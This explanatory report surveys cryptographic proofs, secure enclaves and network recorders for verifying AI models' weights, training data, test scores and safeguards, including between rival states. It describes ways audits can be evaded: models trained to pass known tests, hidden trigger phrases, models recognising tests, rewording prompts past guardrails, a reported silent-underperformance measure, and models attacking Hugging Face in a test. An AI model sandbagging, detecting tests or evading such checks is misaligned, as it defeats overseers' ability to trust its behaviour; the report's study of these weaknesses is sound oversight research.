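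Companies often add hidden instructions to the user's prompt and run separate filters on the answers, so proving that the right weights were used covers only part of what a customer uses. FlashProve would not have revealed Anthropic's missing weapons filters, because the same weights can produce a valid proof with or without a filter. Song proposes committing to the weights, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens, but leaves external filters for later.

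Hidden changes in behaviour are a related problem. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* criticizes a measure that Anthropic described in June for its model Claude Fable. The model's performance would silently get worse if a filter detected that someone was using it to develop advanced AI. FlashProve could expose such a measure if the company switched to other weights or added an instruction that the client couldn't see. It couldn't expose the measure if the company had trained the committed weights to do poor work on certain requests, because every proof would still pass.

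A proof also doesn't show whether an answer is safe. If Maverick wrote a recipe for a nerve agent, FlashProve could prove that the recipe came from Maverick. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar methods that let developers prove a hidden model's score on a whole test, but the score is only as informative as the test.

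A proof about one answer also doesn't cover other copies of the model. A company could prove every answer it sells while internally running the same weights, or a more capable model, without safeguards. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, where no customer could have asked for a proof. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use provable inference to confirm that a company's chips serve only approved models. To do that, regulators would need a complete account of what the chips did, including during the hours for which the company supplied no proofs.

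## Proving facts about hidden training data and test scores

A developer can use FlashProve to show which weights produced an answer, but not what data it trained them on or how well they do on a test. Outsiders often care more about the data and test scores. A photographer may want to know whether a developer used her pictures, and a regulator whether a model learned from instructions for making pathogens. Developers rarely hand over their training data, so cryptographers have tried to answer such questions with proofs.

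### ZkAudit's chain of proofs

In 2024 Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published ZkAudit, which links hidden data, hidden weights and an auditor's question in one chain of proofs. Later systems handle much larger models, but few cover as much of the chain. ZkAudit works in five steps:

1. The developer publishes a separate commitment to each item in its training data.
2. It puts the items in a random order that it cannot choose, because a developer that controls the order can use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model.
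3. It trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public model. For each batch of data, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the change in the weights correctly.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends a question in the form of a program that takes the data and the weights. The developer runs the program and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the sealed data and weights.

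The auditor learns the result and the model's general design, but not the weights or the data.

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer because, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a training run is long, often involves randomness and requires far more computation. ZkAudit therefore handled only small image classifiers and a simple film recommendation system. For one classifier, proving training on a single image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on how precisely the system represented numbers. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. On images of skin diseases, flowers and cars, the classifiers' accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points lower than after ordinary training.

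Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated what several audits would cost in rented computing power:

| Audit | What the developer proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | None of the 1,020 flower photographs in the training data resembles the rights holder's picture | $108 |
| Censorship | How a film ranks against a random sample of other films | $0.42 for a margin of 5 percentage points, $10.59 for 1 point |
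| Changed inputs | How the recommendations would differ if the developer had trained on different data | $8,456 |

The copyright audit costs about 10 cents per image because the developer has to compare every item. At that price, an audit of a billion images would cost about $100 million. The censorship audit is cheap because it uses a sample. The last audit is expensive because the developer has to train the model twice.

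### Proofs of training by 2026

The first practical proofs of training, from 2023, covered only logistic regression, a simple statistical method. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) put their computational overhead at about 4,000 times the training itself for a 4 GB dataset. Later systems covered neural networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes one that proves a training step for a 10-million-parameter network in under a second. *VeriLoRA* (2025) extended such proofs to language models, but only for a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by changing a small set of added weights.

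Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that a full proof for a large language model, including its training, is still impractical. Their system leaves out the training and proves only how well the finished model performs on an auditor's examples.

### What a clean dataset proof can miss

Suppose a regulator has a list of 5,000 documents that explain how to make viruses more dangerous. A developer seals a dataset of one million documents, trains a model on it with a system like ZkAudit, and proves that nothing in the dataset matches the list. The proof is valid, so the developer passes the rule check.

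The model may still have learned from the banned documents. If the matching program looks for identical text, the developer can change one character in each document and all 5,000 will pass. A program that looks for similar text would catch those copies, but it might miss a translation or a careful paraphrase. The proof also doesn't verify what the developer says about the files, so a folder described as licensed textbooks could contain stolen patient records.

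Labels can also be wrong. Each photograph in the skin disease collection comes with a diagnosis. If somebody had labelled melanomas as harmless moles, the developer could still have used ZkAudit to prove that it trained the model correctly on those labels. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list manipulated data as a major limitation. They add in an appendix that an auditor also needs to be convinced that the data are valid and that the developer prepared them correctly.

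ZkAudit rules out some undeclared training. If the developer started from random weights, the proofs account for every change between those and the final weights, so the developer cannot have added a secret round of training. If it started from a public model, that model may already have learned from the banned documents. The developer could also train a second, secret model on the banned documents, have it write a million new documents, and use those as the official dataset. No proof about one model can show that the developer has not trained another.

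### Certificates of test scores

A test can reveal a model's dangerous knowledge regardless of how the model acquired it. South and colleagues designed a certificate that lets a developer prove a hidden model's test score. The developer picks a test, runs the model on every question, and proves that the model produced each answer. Every proof includes the same short fingerprint of the model's weights. Customers can later demand a proof for an answer they received and compare its fingerprint with the one on the certificate.

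The simplest certificate is a bundle of all the proofs. Anyone can use it to recount the score and look for patterns that the developer didn't mention, such as a face recognition system working best on white men. But rivals could use the published answers to train a copy of the model. A further proof can hide the answers and reveal only the total score, but then the public can't look for such patterns.

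The costs in 2024 limited these certificates to very small models:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| nanoGPT, a tiny version of a modern language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |

For a language model, one output is one token. Proving nanoGPT's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions would have taken about 32 days on one machine. At FlashProve's speed, proving the same number of answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has more than a million times as many parameters, would take about two and a half hours. The hardware was different, but proving time is clearly no longer the main obstacle for short tests.

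A more serious weakness is that the developer knows the test in advance. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well on that one test, serve that same model to customers and pass every check. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a developer could certify a model as more than 99 percent accurate on the audit data even though it scored below 30 percent on fresh samples of the same kind.

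### Fix the model, then draw the test

The remedy is for the auditor to choose the test items after the developer can no longer change the model. In Liang and colleagues' procedure, the auditor first announces what it will measure and which results are acceptable. The developer then publishes a commitment to its weights. After that, the auditor chooses the test items, and the developer proves the model's result on them.

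How much a perfect score shows depends on the number of items. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of all inputs of some kind, and the auditor draws n of them independently. The model passes every item with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

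For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. With 1,000 items and no failures, the bound is about 0.3 percent. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. The probability that the rate is below 0.3 percent also depends on how likely a high failure rate was before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

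Failures raise the upper bound quickly. In the invented case, the model failed 3 of 100 tasks and the limit was 5 percent. Even if the tasks were a fresh random sample, the upper bound would be 7.6 percent, so the auditor could not conclude that the model was within the limit. To bring the bound below 5 percent, the auditor would need 153 tasks with three failures, or 59 with none.

The items also have to be independent. If the auditor writes 50 questions and makes 20 slightly reworded versions of each, the test may provide little more information than 50 independent items would, which gives a bound of 6 percent.

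A developer that fails can adjust its model and try again, so the auditor should publish the number of attempts. Suppose 20 models each have a true failure rate of 0.3 percent, and each takes a fresh test of 1,000 items. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 64 percent. The auditor also needs new items for every attempt, because the developer has seen the old ones.

Even a sound bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. Testing a model on a thousand plainly worded requests for help with nerve agents gives little evidence about how it will respond to requests that an attacker has rewritten fifty times to get past its defences. A bound of 0.3 percent also allows 3,000 failures in a million requests. And if a developer has trained a model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, a random sample will almost certainly not contain that phrase.

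The model might also recognize the test. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars detected laboratory tests and changed how the engine ran. An auditor could make an AI test harder to detect by drawing the items from real users' requests, with names and other personal details removed. But so few users ask about dangerous topics such as nerve agents that such a test would mostly measure harmless behaviour.

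Proving time need not prevent a fresh test of a mid-sized model. Liang and colleagues estimate it at 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. At that rate, 1,000 items would take about 36 hours on one GPU. A complete system may be slower, because they added up separate measurements of the main operations, which they ran on made-up numbers.

Their method works best when a formula can score the result, for example by measuring how likely the model is to give a particular refusal. If the model writes a free-form answer, a person or another model has to judge whether it is harmful. In the invented case, the grading model misjudged harmfulness, and proving that the tested model gave those answers would not have revealed the mistake.

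An auditor can use the same method to look for banned training data. Models usually predict text they trained on unusually well, so the auditor could choose a document from the regulator's list and demand a proof of how well the model predicts it. A very good prediction is suspicious, though the model may have trained on the same passages quoted elsewhere. The document could also have been in the training data even if the model predicts it poorly, because models forget much of their training data.

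### Connecting the data to the world

Developers can also strengthen the evidence about the data itself. Some cameras now sign each photograph with a digital key and record its time and location. A valid signature is good evidence that the picture came from that camera. However, the auditor has to rely on the manufacturer to protect the key, and a signed photograph of a screen can still show a fake image.

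Signatures also stop matching when somebody crops or resizes the picture, as developers usually do before training. Editing software can sign the new version, but then the auditor has to trust that software. Balan and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs that the edited picture came from the signed original through permitted changes only, and the fastest take less than a second. But in 2025 they found no system that connected such proofs from the original data through training to a model's answers. Text is harder still because there is no camera to sign it. A publisher could sign its articles, but the signature would show only who published them, not whether they were true.

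Another option is to get the data from a source that both sides trust. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data to developers. The auditor would then have to trust the people who collected the data instead of the developer's description of it. A developer could also train on its own private data before using the trust's data. The proposal therefore requires evidence that training began from random weights and used only the trust's data.

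*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a "proof of training data", in which the developer gives a verifier the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. A model is briefly especially good at predicting text it has just seen, so the verifier can test whether each saved copy fits the data that the developer says came just before it. These tests can take as little as 1.3 percent of the computation used in the original training, although the verifier may also have to re-run parts of the training.

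The tests can catch a developer that skipped much of the declared data, but not one that added a modest amount in a few places. The 5,000 banned documents could be such an addition. The developer also has to show the verifier nearly everything it wanted to keep secret and trust the verifier not to leak it.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduced how much the developer has to reveal. Their software records a fingerprint of the data and the weights at every update, and a verifier can use these records to check whether a particular text was used in training. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long as it did without the software, a far smaller overhead than a zero-knowledge proof of the same run would add.

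In the fast version, the recording program runs on the developer's machines with its code scrambled. The auditor has to assume that the developer can't alter or imitate the program, which is a weaker basis for trust than the mathematics behind ZkAudit. The system also checks a random 1 percent of the updates by repeating them. If a developer used banned documents in only ten updates, these checks would miss all ten about 90 percent of the time.

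None of these methods shows that a label is correct. A doctor's signature on a diagnosis proves who made it, but the diagnosis may still be wrong. An auditor could check the labels by looking at a small part of the hidden data. ZkAudit seals each item separately, so the developer could open 300 skin photographs, chosen at random by the auditor, and show them to an independent dermatologist. If the dermatologist found no wrong diagnoses, the 3/n rule would put the share of wrong labels below about 1 percent, and the developer would have revealed only 300 of its 15,557 images. A sample of that size would be almost useless for finding rare items. If 50 banned documents were hidden among a million, 300 random picks would have about a 1.5 percent chance of including any of them.

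## Running tests inside secure hardware

A small sample of hidden data can miss rare items, and a zero-knowledge proof that covers every item takes a lot of computation. Secure hardware can examine all the data with less computation. The developer and the evaluator send their secrets to a machine that neither can look into, and the machine releases only the result. But both have to trust the company that made the chip.

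### How an enclave shows what it is running

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Early enclaves held one small program each. Newer ones hold a whole virtual computer with its own operating system, and some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have a matching protected mode. An outsider can learn what an enclave is running in four steps:

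1. Isolation: the chip creates a new encryption key when the enclave starts. It encrypts data before storing them in memory and, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, decrypts them only for the calculation itself. An operator who copies the memory gets scrambled data.
2. Measurement: before each layer of software takes control, the layer beneath it records its hash. The record runs from the start-up code to the test program, and changing one character of the code gives a different hash.
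3. Signature: the manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from it. The chip uses this key to sign a report that contains the hashes. This signed report is a hardware attestation. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. Comparison: the outsider builds the program from its published source code, computes the hash and compares it with the one in the report.

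The outsider also sends a fresh random number, which the report must include, so the operator can't reuse an old report. The report contains an encryption key that the enclave has just created, and only that enclave can decrypt data encrypted with it. Without this key in the report, the operator could show a genuine report from one machine and direct the data to another.

Two parties can use the same enclave to run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. In the invented case, the evaluator would bring the 100 dangerous tasks and the developer the weights. They first agree on a program that anyone can read, which runs the model on the tasks, counts the failures and outputs the count. Each party checks the report and then sends its secret in encrypted form. The enclave outputs "3" and shuts down.

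Zero-knowledge proofs like FlashProve's don't hide the tasks from the developer, who needs them to run the model and build the proof. An enclave can hide them, but both parties have to read its program carefully, because the attestation would be just as valid if the program contained a line that sent the tasks to the developer.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) connects a test of this sort to the answers that users later receive. The developer supplies the weights, and an auditor supplies the test program and the questions after agreeing on them with a regulator. The enclaves can run on a cloud company's machines, and nobody has to trust that company as long as they trust the maker of the secure hardware, although in the prototype Amazon was both the cloud company and the hardware maker.

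The protocol has three steps:

1. Preparation: the developer may load its model into an enclave that compresses it. The enclave publishes a signed statement with the hashes of the full and the compressed model.
2. Audit: a fresh enclave receives the model from the developer and the test from the auditor. It runs the test in a walled-off area, so that neither party's code can interfere with the result. It then publishes the overall result in a public log, with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
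3. Use: another enclave loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement that links it to the model and the audit result.

The last step addresses the problem with Llama 4 Maverick, because a developer that earned its score with a special version could not attach that score to another version's answers.

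For the prototype, the researchers compressed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests: multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, a summarizing task, and ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to chatbots. They then repeated the tests twice, once without an enclave and once on a GPU with the uncompressed model.

| | Enclave on an ordinary processor | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
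|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a model answer | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was about 110 times slower. The cost ratio of 21.7 in the paper's summary is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the gap between the enclave and the GPU arose because Amazon's enclaves could not use a GPU. The enclave itself slightly more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps five times with a GPU that supports enclaves.

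If each of 500 answers were 300 tokens long, the test would take almost 23 hours and cost $8.70 in the enclave, compared with about 12 minutes and 18 cents on the GPU. An auditor could easily afford the enclave test for a model of this size, but not for one a hundred times larger.

Compression is a bigger concern than overhead. The signed statement from the preparation step proves that the small model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model answered noticeably fewer knowledge questions correctly, though this may be partly because it could only handle shorter texts. Its rate of toxic answers was nearly the same, but the test used only 500 prompts, so the difference of 0.2 percentage points is a single answer. If a company audits the compressed model and sells the full one, the audit is only approximate evidence about the product.

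Users also see only the overall result. If a grading model misjudged some answers, the log would contain a wrong count with a valid signature. The regulator could notice the weakness by reading the test program, but the public could not.

### Trials with Anthropic and Google

The nonprofit OpenMined, which develops software for sharing private data, tried enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, in place of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset in place of its confidential questions. The trial ran in an H100 enclave in Microsoft's cloud.

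Each side first published a mock version of its material so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real material. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time.

The pilot showed that two organizations could complete the procedure. It did not show that either would trust an enclave with something valuable, because GPT-2 and the biology questions were already public. The evaluators could also see the model's full design, which the developer of a closed model would want to hide.

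On 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced tests of a private Google model with private questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) published the technical details in *Double Blind Evals*. The tests ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, on one H100 GPU in Google's cloud.

Two groups tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI developers, used questions from a reserve that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds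 that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so they could catch a harmful answer that a grading model might miss. In Attestable Audits, only a total leaves the enclave. Reading the answers improves the test but reveals more about the model. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so outsiders learned that the test was possible but not how Gemini had done.

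The technical report lists three limitations that the testers had to accept. The first concerned the program that runs the model, which developers often want to hide along with the weights. Google was meant to black out the secret parts, while software confirmed that these parts used only approved functions, none of which could send data out. But Google's program relied on too many private components for this to work, so nobody outside could inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and agreed to go ahead. The second was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build process uses private signing keys. The third was that Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

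Google built the model, supplied the cloud and vouched for the enclave that was meant to hide AVERI's questions from Google. This arrangement protects well against accidents, such as an engineer adding a log of test prompts to the training data. It protects less well against deliberate cheating by Google, although Google would have had to tamper with a security product it sells to others.

AVERI also needed to know that Google had loaded the same weights it serves to customers. A hash of the weights can show this only if the customer-facing service reports the same hash from its own enclave, as in the last step of Attestable Audits.

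### Proving that a safeguard ran

Developers can also use enclaves to prove that a safety filter, or guardrail, handled a particular answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this for AI agents, which use tools and send messages on someone's behalf, in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They put an open-source guardrail, which screens what an agent receives, writes or does, in an enclave that recorded the guardrail's hash. They then loaded the developer's private agent behind the guardrail. With each answer, the user can request a signed report that covers the guardrail, the prompt and the answer.

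The researchers altered the guardrail's code ten times, the signed report a hundred times and the answer a hundred times, and the check caught every change. Generating and screening answers took 34 percent longer on average, and producing the report added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, or 18.5 times as much, because the enclave needs more memory.

A report can be valid even when the guardrail made the wrong decision. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails, labels text as safe or unsafe, and it caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples in ToxicChat. At that rate, about 46 of every 100 unsafe answers would reach users with a valid report. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that developers should not advertise proof-of-guardrail as "proof of safety".

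A dishonest developer can raise the guardrail's error rate. Because the guardrail is public, the developer can test different wordings on its own copy until it finds one that gets harmful text through. The agent might also switch the guardrail off if a flaw in the surrounding program let it run commands inside the enclave. In the experiments, Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service. The attestation could show that the program had called that service, but users had to trust the service to run the right model.

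A proof of this sort could also have exposed a different kind of failure, Anthropic's missing weapons filters. Answers on the contractors' platforms would have lacked a valid report, and anyone there who checked for one could have noticed. Anthropic might not want to publish its filters, since attackers could also use them to practise evading them. An outside evaluator could inspect the filters in confidence and publish only their hash, but users would then have to trust the evaluator's judgment.

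### A language model that audits company records

Enclaves could also help outsiders check a company's internal records. Under one proposal, the company and an auditor sign a plan that specifies an open language model, the exact question it will answer and the form of the answer. The company sends encrypted records to the enclave, where the model reads them and answers. For example, the auditor might ask once a week whether the company had trained a model on its own written reasoning. If the enclave releases only "yes" or "no", at most 52 bits of information leave the company in a year, which is too little to reveal a sizeable trade secret.

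Under the proposal, a company that thinks the model has misread a document can appeal by submitting further evidence to the enclave. A public record of appeals would show whether the company kept changing its documents until one passed. The company could also download the same open model and look for wording that misleads it. To make this harder, the enclave could choose at random among several models.

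The main problem is that the model can read only the records it receives, and a more capable model would have the same limit. Suppose an auditor had asked in 2025 whether Anthropic's weapons filters screened every conversation. If the company had supplied the logs of its ordinary public service, the model would have found a filter result for each conversation and answered "yes". The enclave could have proved that this model read those logs and gave that answer, but the logs would not have included the contractors' platforms.

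The proposal partly deals with this by first having a human evaluator find out which systems the company has and connect them to the enclave. The evaluator returns from time to time to check that the connections still work and that no new system has appeared. Between visits, the enclave can run routine checks without anyone reading confidential files. How complete the records are still depends on what the evaluator found.

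### What people still have to trust

The chip maker is the hardest party to avoid trusting. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who controls the chip maker's keys could sign a valid report about any software without having the chip. Buyers can't check how the chip maker generated the keys or who has copies.

The parties could run the same test on hardware from two companies and compare the results, so that a single dishonest manufacturer could not fake the score. But each enclave would hold the weights and the questions, so a leak from either would expose them. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

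Checking the published code requires readers who can understand it and rebuild it exactly. Even then, the hash may omit settings that change how the program behaves, a problem the security firm Trail of Bits warned about when it audited WhatsApp's enclave design. If such a setting turns a safety filter on or off, the hash is the same either way.

Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated current enclaves, so it matters who has custody of the hardware. Locked cages and cameras keep out a curious technician but do little to stop the organization that owns the building.

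The developer also chooses what to load into the enclave. The enclave's report covers only what runs inside it, so the developer could release a different version of the model or run a copy without safeguards on another machine.

Recent events are a reason for caution about services that advertise enclaves. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs only enclave-based services. The enclaves may not have failed, since a prompt can also leak from software outside them.

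### Company audits and hostile states

Supporters and critics of enclaves largely agree that these weaknesses exist but disagree about how much they matter, which depends on who might exploit them.

Trask and colleagues think an enclave gives strong protection in audits of companies if the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to conspire against the user. Gloria Z says Apple, WhatsApp and Google already use enclaves to assure customers that the companies can't read their private data. Companies already pay for much of the engineering that auditors need, then, because their customers want privacy. Miller notes that OpenAI said in November it was testing a similar service.

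Rival states would be much more dangerous opponents. A government could own the chips it wanted to cheat with, pressure the chip maker, and spend years looking for a flaw. Gloria Z considers today's enclaves unacceptably vulnerable in that setting, but believes many of the problems can be fixed. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose new hardware instead. Every side could inspect its design, and its sealed case would erase the chip's keys if anyone tried to open it. They are confident some version is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

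The case for company audits is stronger, but it depends on where the hardware is located. A developer that hosts the test in its own data centre has the same physical access as a state would, but it has more to fear from being caught tampering because it could lose customers or be sued. An evaluator can also insist on using someone else's data centre, whereas two hostile governments might not find one that both trust.

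### Enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs?

Nvidia says the H100's protected mode slows computing by less than 5 percent, whereas FlashProve needs more than 70 times the usual computing. This comparison slightly overstates the H100's advantage, because the 5 percent leaves out the time people spend reviewing code and agreeing on the test. Trask and colleagues found that this work, rather than computing, was now the main obstacle.

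| | FlashProve | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights from the evaluator | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the questions from the developer | No | Yes |
| Can cover filters and the random choice of words | No | Yes, if they run inside the enclave |
| Who or what people must trust | The mathematics and the checking program | The chip maker, the holder of the machine and the published code |
| What happens if the protection fails | The checking program could accept a false proof, or a proof could leak weights | Someone could forge a report or read the weights and questions |

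Of the two methods, only an enclave is practical for long tests such as METR's programming tasks. Enclaves also run a model's normal software, so the developer doesn't have to convert it into whole-number equations. The largest models need many chips working together, but the trials with Anthropic and Google each used one GPU.

FlashProve is the better choice when the evaluator suspects the chip maker or the owner of the data centre, because nobody can forge its proofs by opening up a machine. An evaluator could also combine the two methods by running the full test in an enclave and then demanding zero-knowledge proofs for a few short answers, chosen at random. The developer would see those few questions and would have to run the same whole-number version of the model both times. But a forged enclave report would no longer be enough to hide that the developer had tested a different model.

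## Checking a declared training run between rival states

Two rival states may have no chip maker or data centre that both trust, so they may be unable to agree on an enclave where they can run a test. Suppose countries A and B agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 operations until certain safety tests are complete. A declares what its data centres computed this year, and B has to check the declaration. A won't show B its weights, code or training data, because B could use them to catch up. B has to assume that A's government, AI companies and chip suppliers would all help hide a violation.

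No such treaty exists yet, but researchers have worked out in some detail how states could check one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide B's task into four parts:

1. Confirm that A really ran the computations it declared.
2. Confirm that those computations obeyed the rules.
3. Confirm that A's known data centres did nothing else on a large scale.
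4. Confirm that A has no large data centres that B doesn't know about.

A perfect zero-knowledge proof of the declared training run would cover only the first two. A could train a permitted model with 10^25 operations, prove every step, and still train a forbidden model in another building. A would cheat wherever B's checks are weakest, so the arrangement is only about as strong as those checks.

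Even the first part is difficult if A supplies all the evidence. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that a developer could fabricate a consistent set of commitments for a computation that never took place. A could then claim that its chips were busy with this phantom run when they were training the forbidden model. The researchers therefore want an independent witness on the network.

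### Recording the traffic

The witness would be a recorder on the data centre's cables. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Every cable between A's AI servers and the outside world passes through a recorder. It computes a hash of each batch of traffic and sends B only the hashes.
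2. A stores the traffic itself.
3. Later, B picks some of the hashes at random, and A has to produce the traffic that matches them.
4. Computers in a sealed area repeat the computation that A says produced this traffic, and compare the results.
5. B learns whether the results match and whether the computation obeyed the rules.

The hashes act as commitments, so A fails the check if it can't produce matching traffic.

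Both sides need protection from the equipment. B's recorder reads A's secret traffic, so A needs to know that only hashes leave the building. A splitter on the outgoing cable gives A a copy of everything B receives, which A can check against hashes recomputed from its own records. The simplest splitter is a pair of glass fibres fused together, which both sides can inspect under a microscope.

The computers that repeat the work are harder to agree on. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that both sides guard. B would supply and secure the machines, while A would control what information leaves the room. Cankaya would instead put three clusters inside A's own data centre, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. No result would leave unless all three clusters produced the same one.

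B needs to repeat only a little of the work. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 random checks without a mismatch put the upper bound on false records at 0.1 percent, however many records there are. That may be good enough for a training run, but it may not be for a chatbot service, because Cankaya estimates that 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 percent of those is 17 million.

A mismatch would not prove that A cheated, because a random hardware error can also change a result. The two states would therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. The treaty would soon collapse if B treated every error as a violation. The procedure would also need to keep A from blaming every violation on an error, since the checks would then not deter cheating.

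Recorders on the outer cables also capture only what enters and leaves the building, not the computing inside. A could train a forbidden model and use it there, or smuggle the weights out in ordinary chatbot answers. The comparison has to tolerate small rounding errors, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Repeating the computation exactly would close this gap. Cankaya has achieved this in software for a model with 4 billion parameters, but the program is slow.

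Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would place recorders between the machines of the training cluster to observe the training itself. They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. However, the system does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models like Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their parameters for each token. It therefore leaves out much of how developers now train their best models.

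### Accounting for the chips' time

B can also compare what A declared with what A's chips could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the total:

computing done = peak speed of a chip × utilisation × active time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose one of A's sites has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and they can run at 40 percent utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

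10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) × 10^4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

If the total capacity of A's chips is 100 units, and A declares 92 units and supports them with recorded traffic and repeated samples, at most 8 units, or about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, remain for hidden work. That capacity may simply have gone unused, since chips break down and wait for repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 interruptions in 54 days.

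At this one site, the 8 percent gap is far too small for a run of 10^26 operations, but the same gap across forty such sites would be enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so B has to add up the gaps across sites. Developers also find ways to train equally capable models with less computing, which makes a gap of any given size more dangerous every year.

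The limit of 8 units also depends on the utilisation figure. If A's software reaches 50 percent, the site could have done 125 units, leaving 33 unexplained. B could assume 50 percent to be safe, but then an honest site that manages only 40 percent would also seem to be hiding 33 units. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task, hardware and software. They suggest that B could help A reach the assumed efficiency, which would mean giving technology to a rival.

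A could also do the hidden work with less precise numbers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that Nvidia's A100 chip can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit whole numbers as with the 16-bit numbers common in AI. A could therefore do 16 units of hidden work in the time needed for 8 units of ordinary work, although each 8-bit operation may be less useful for training.

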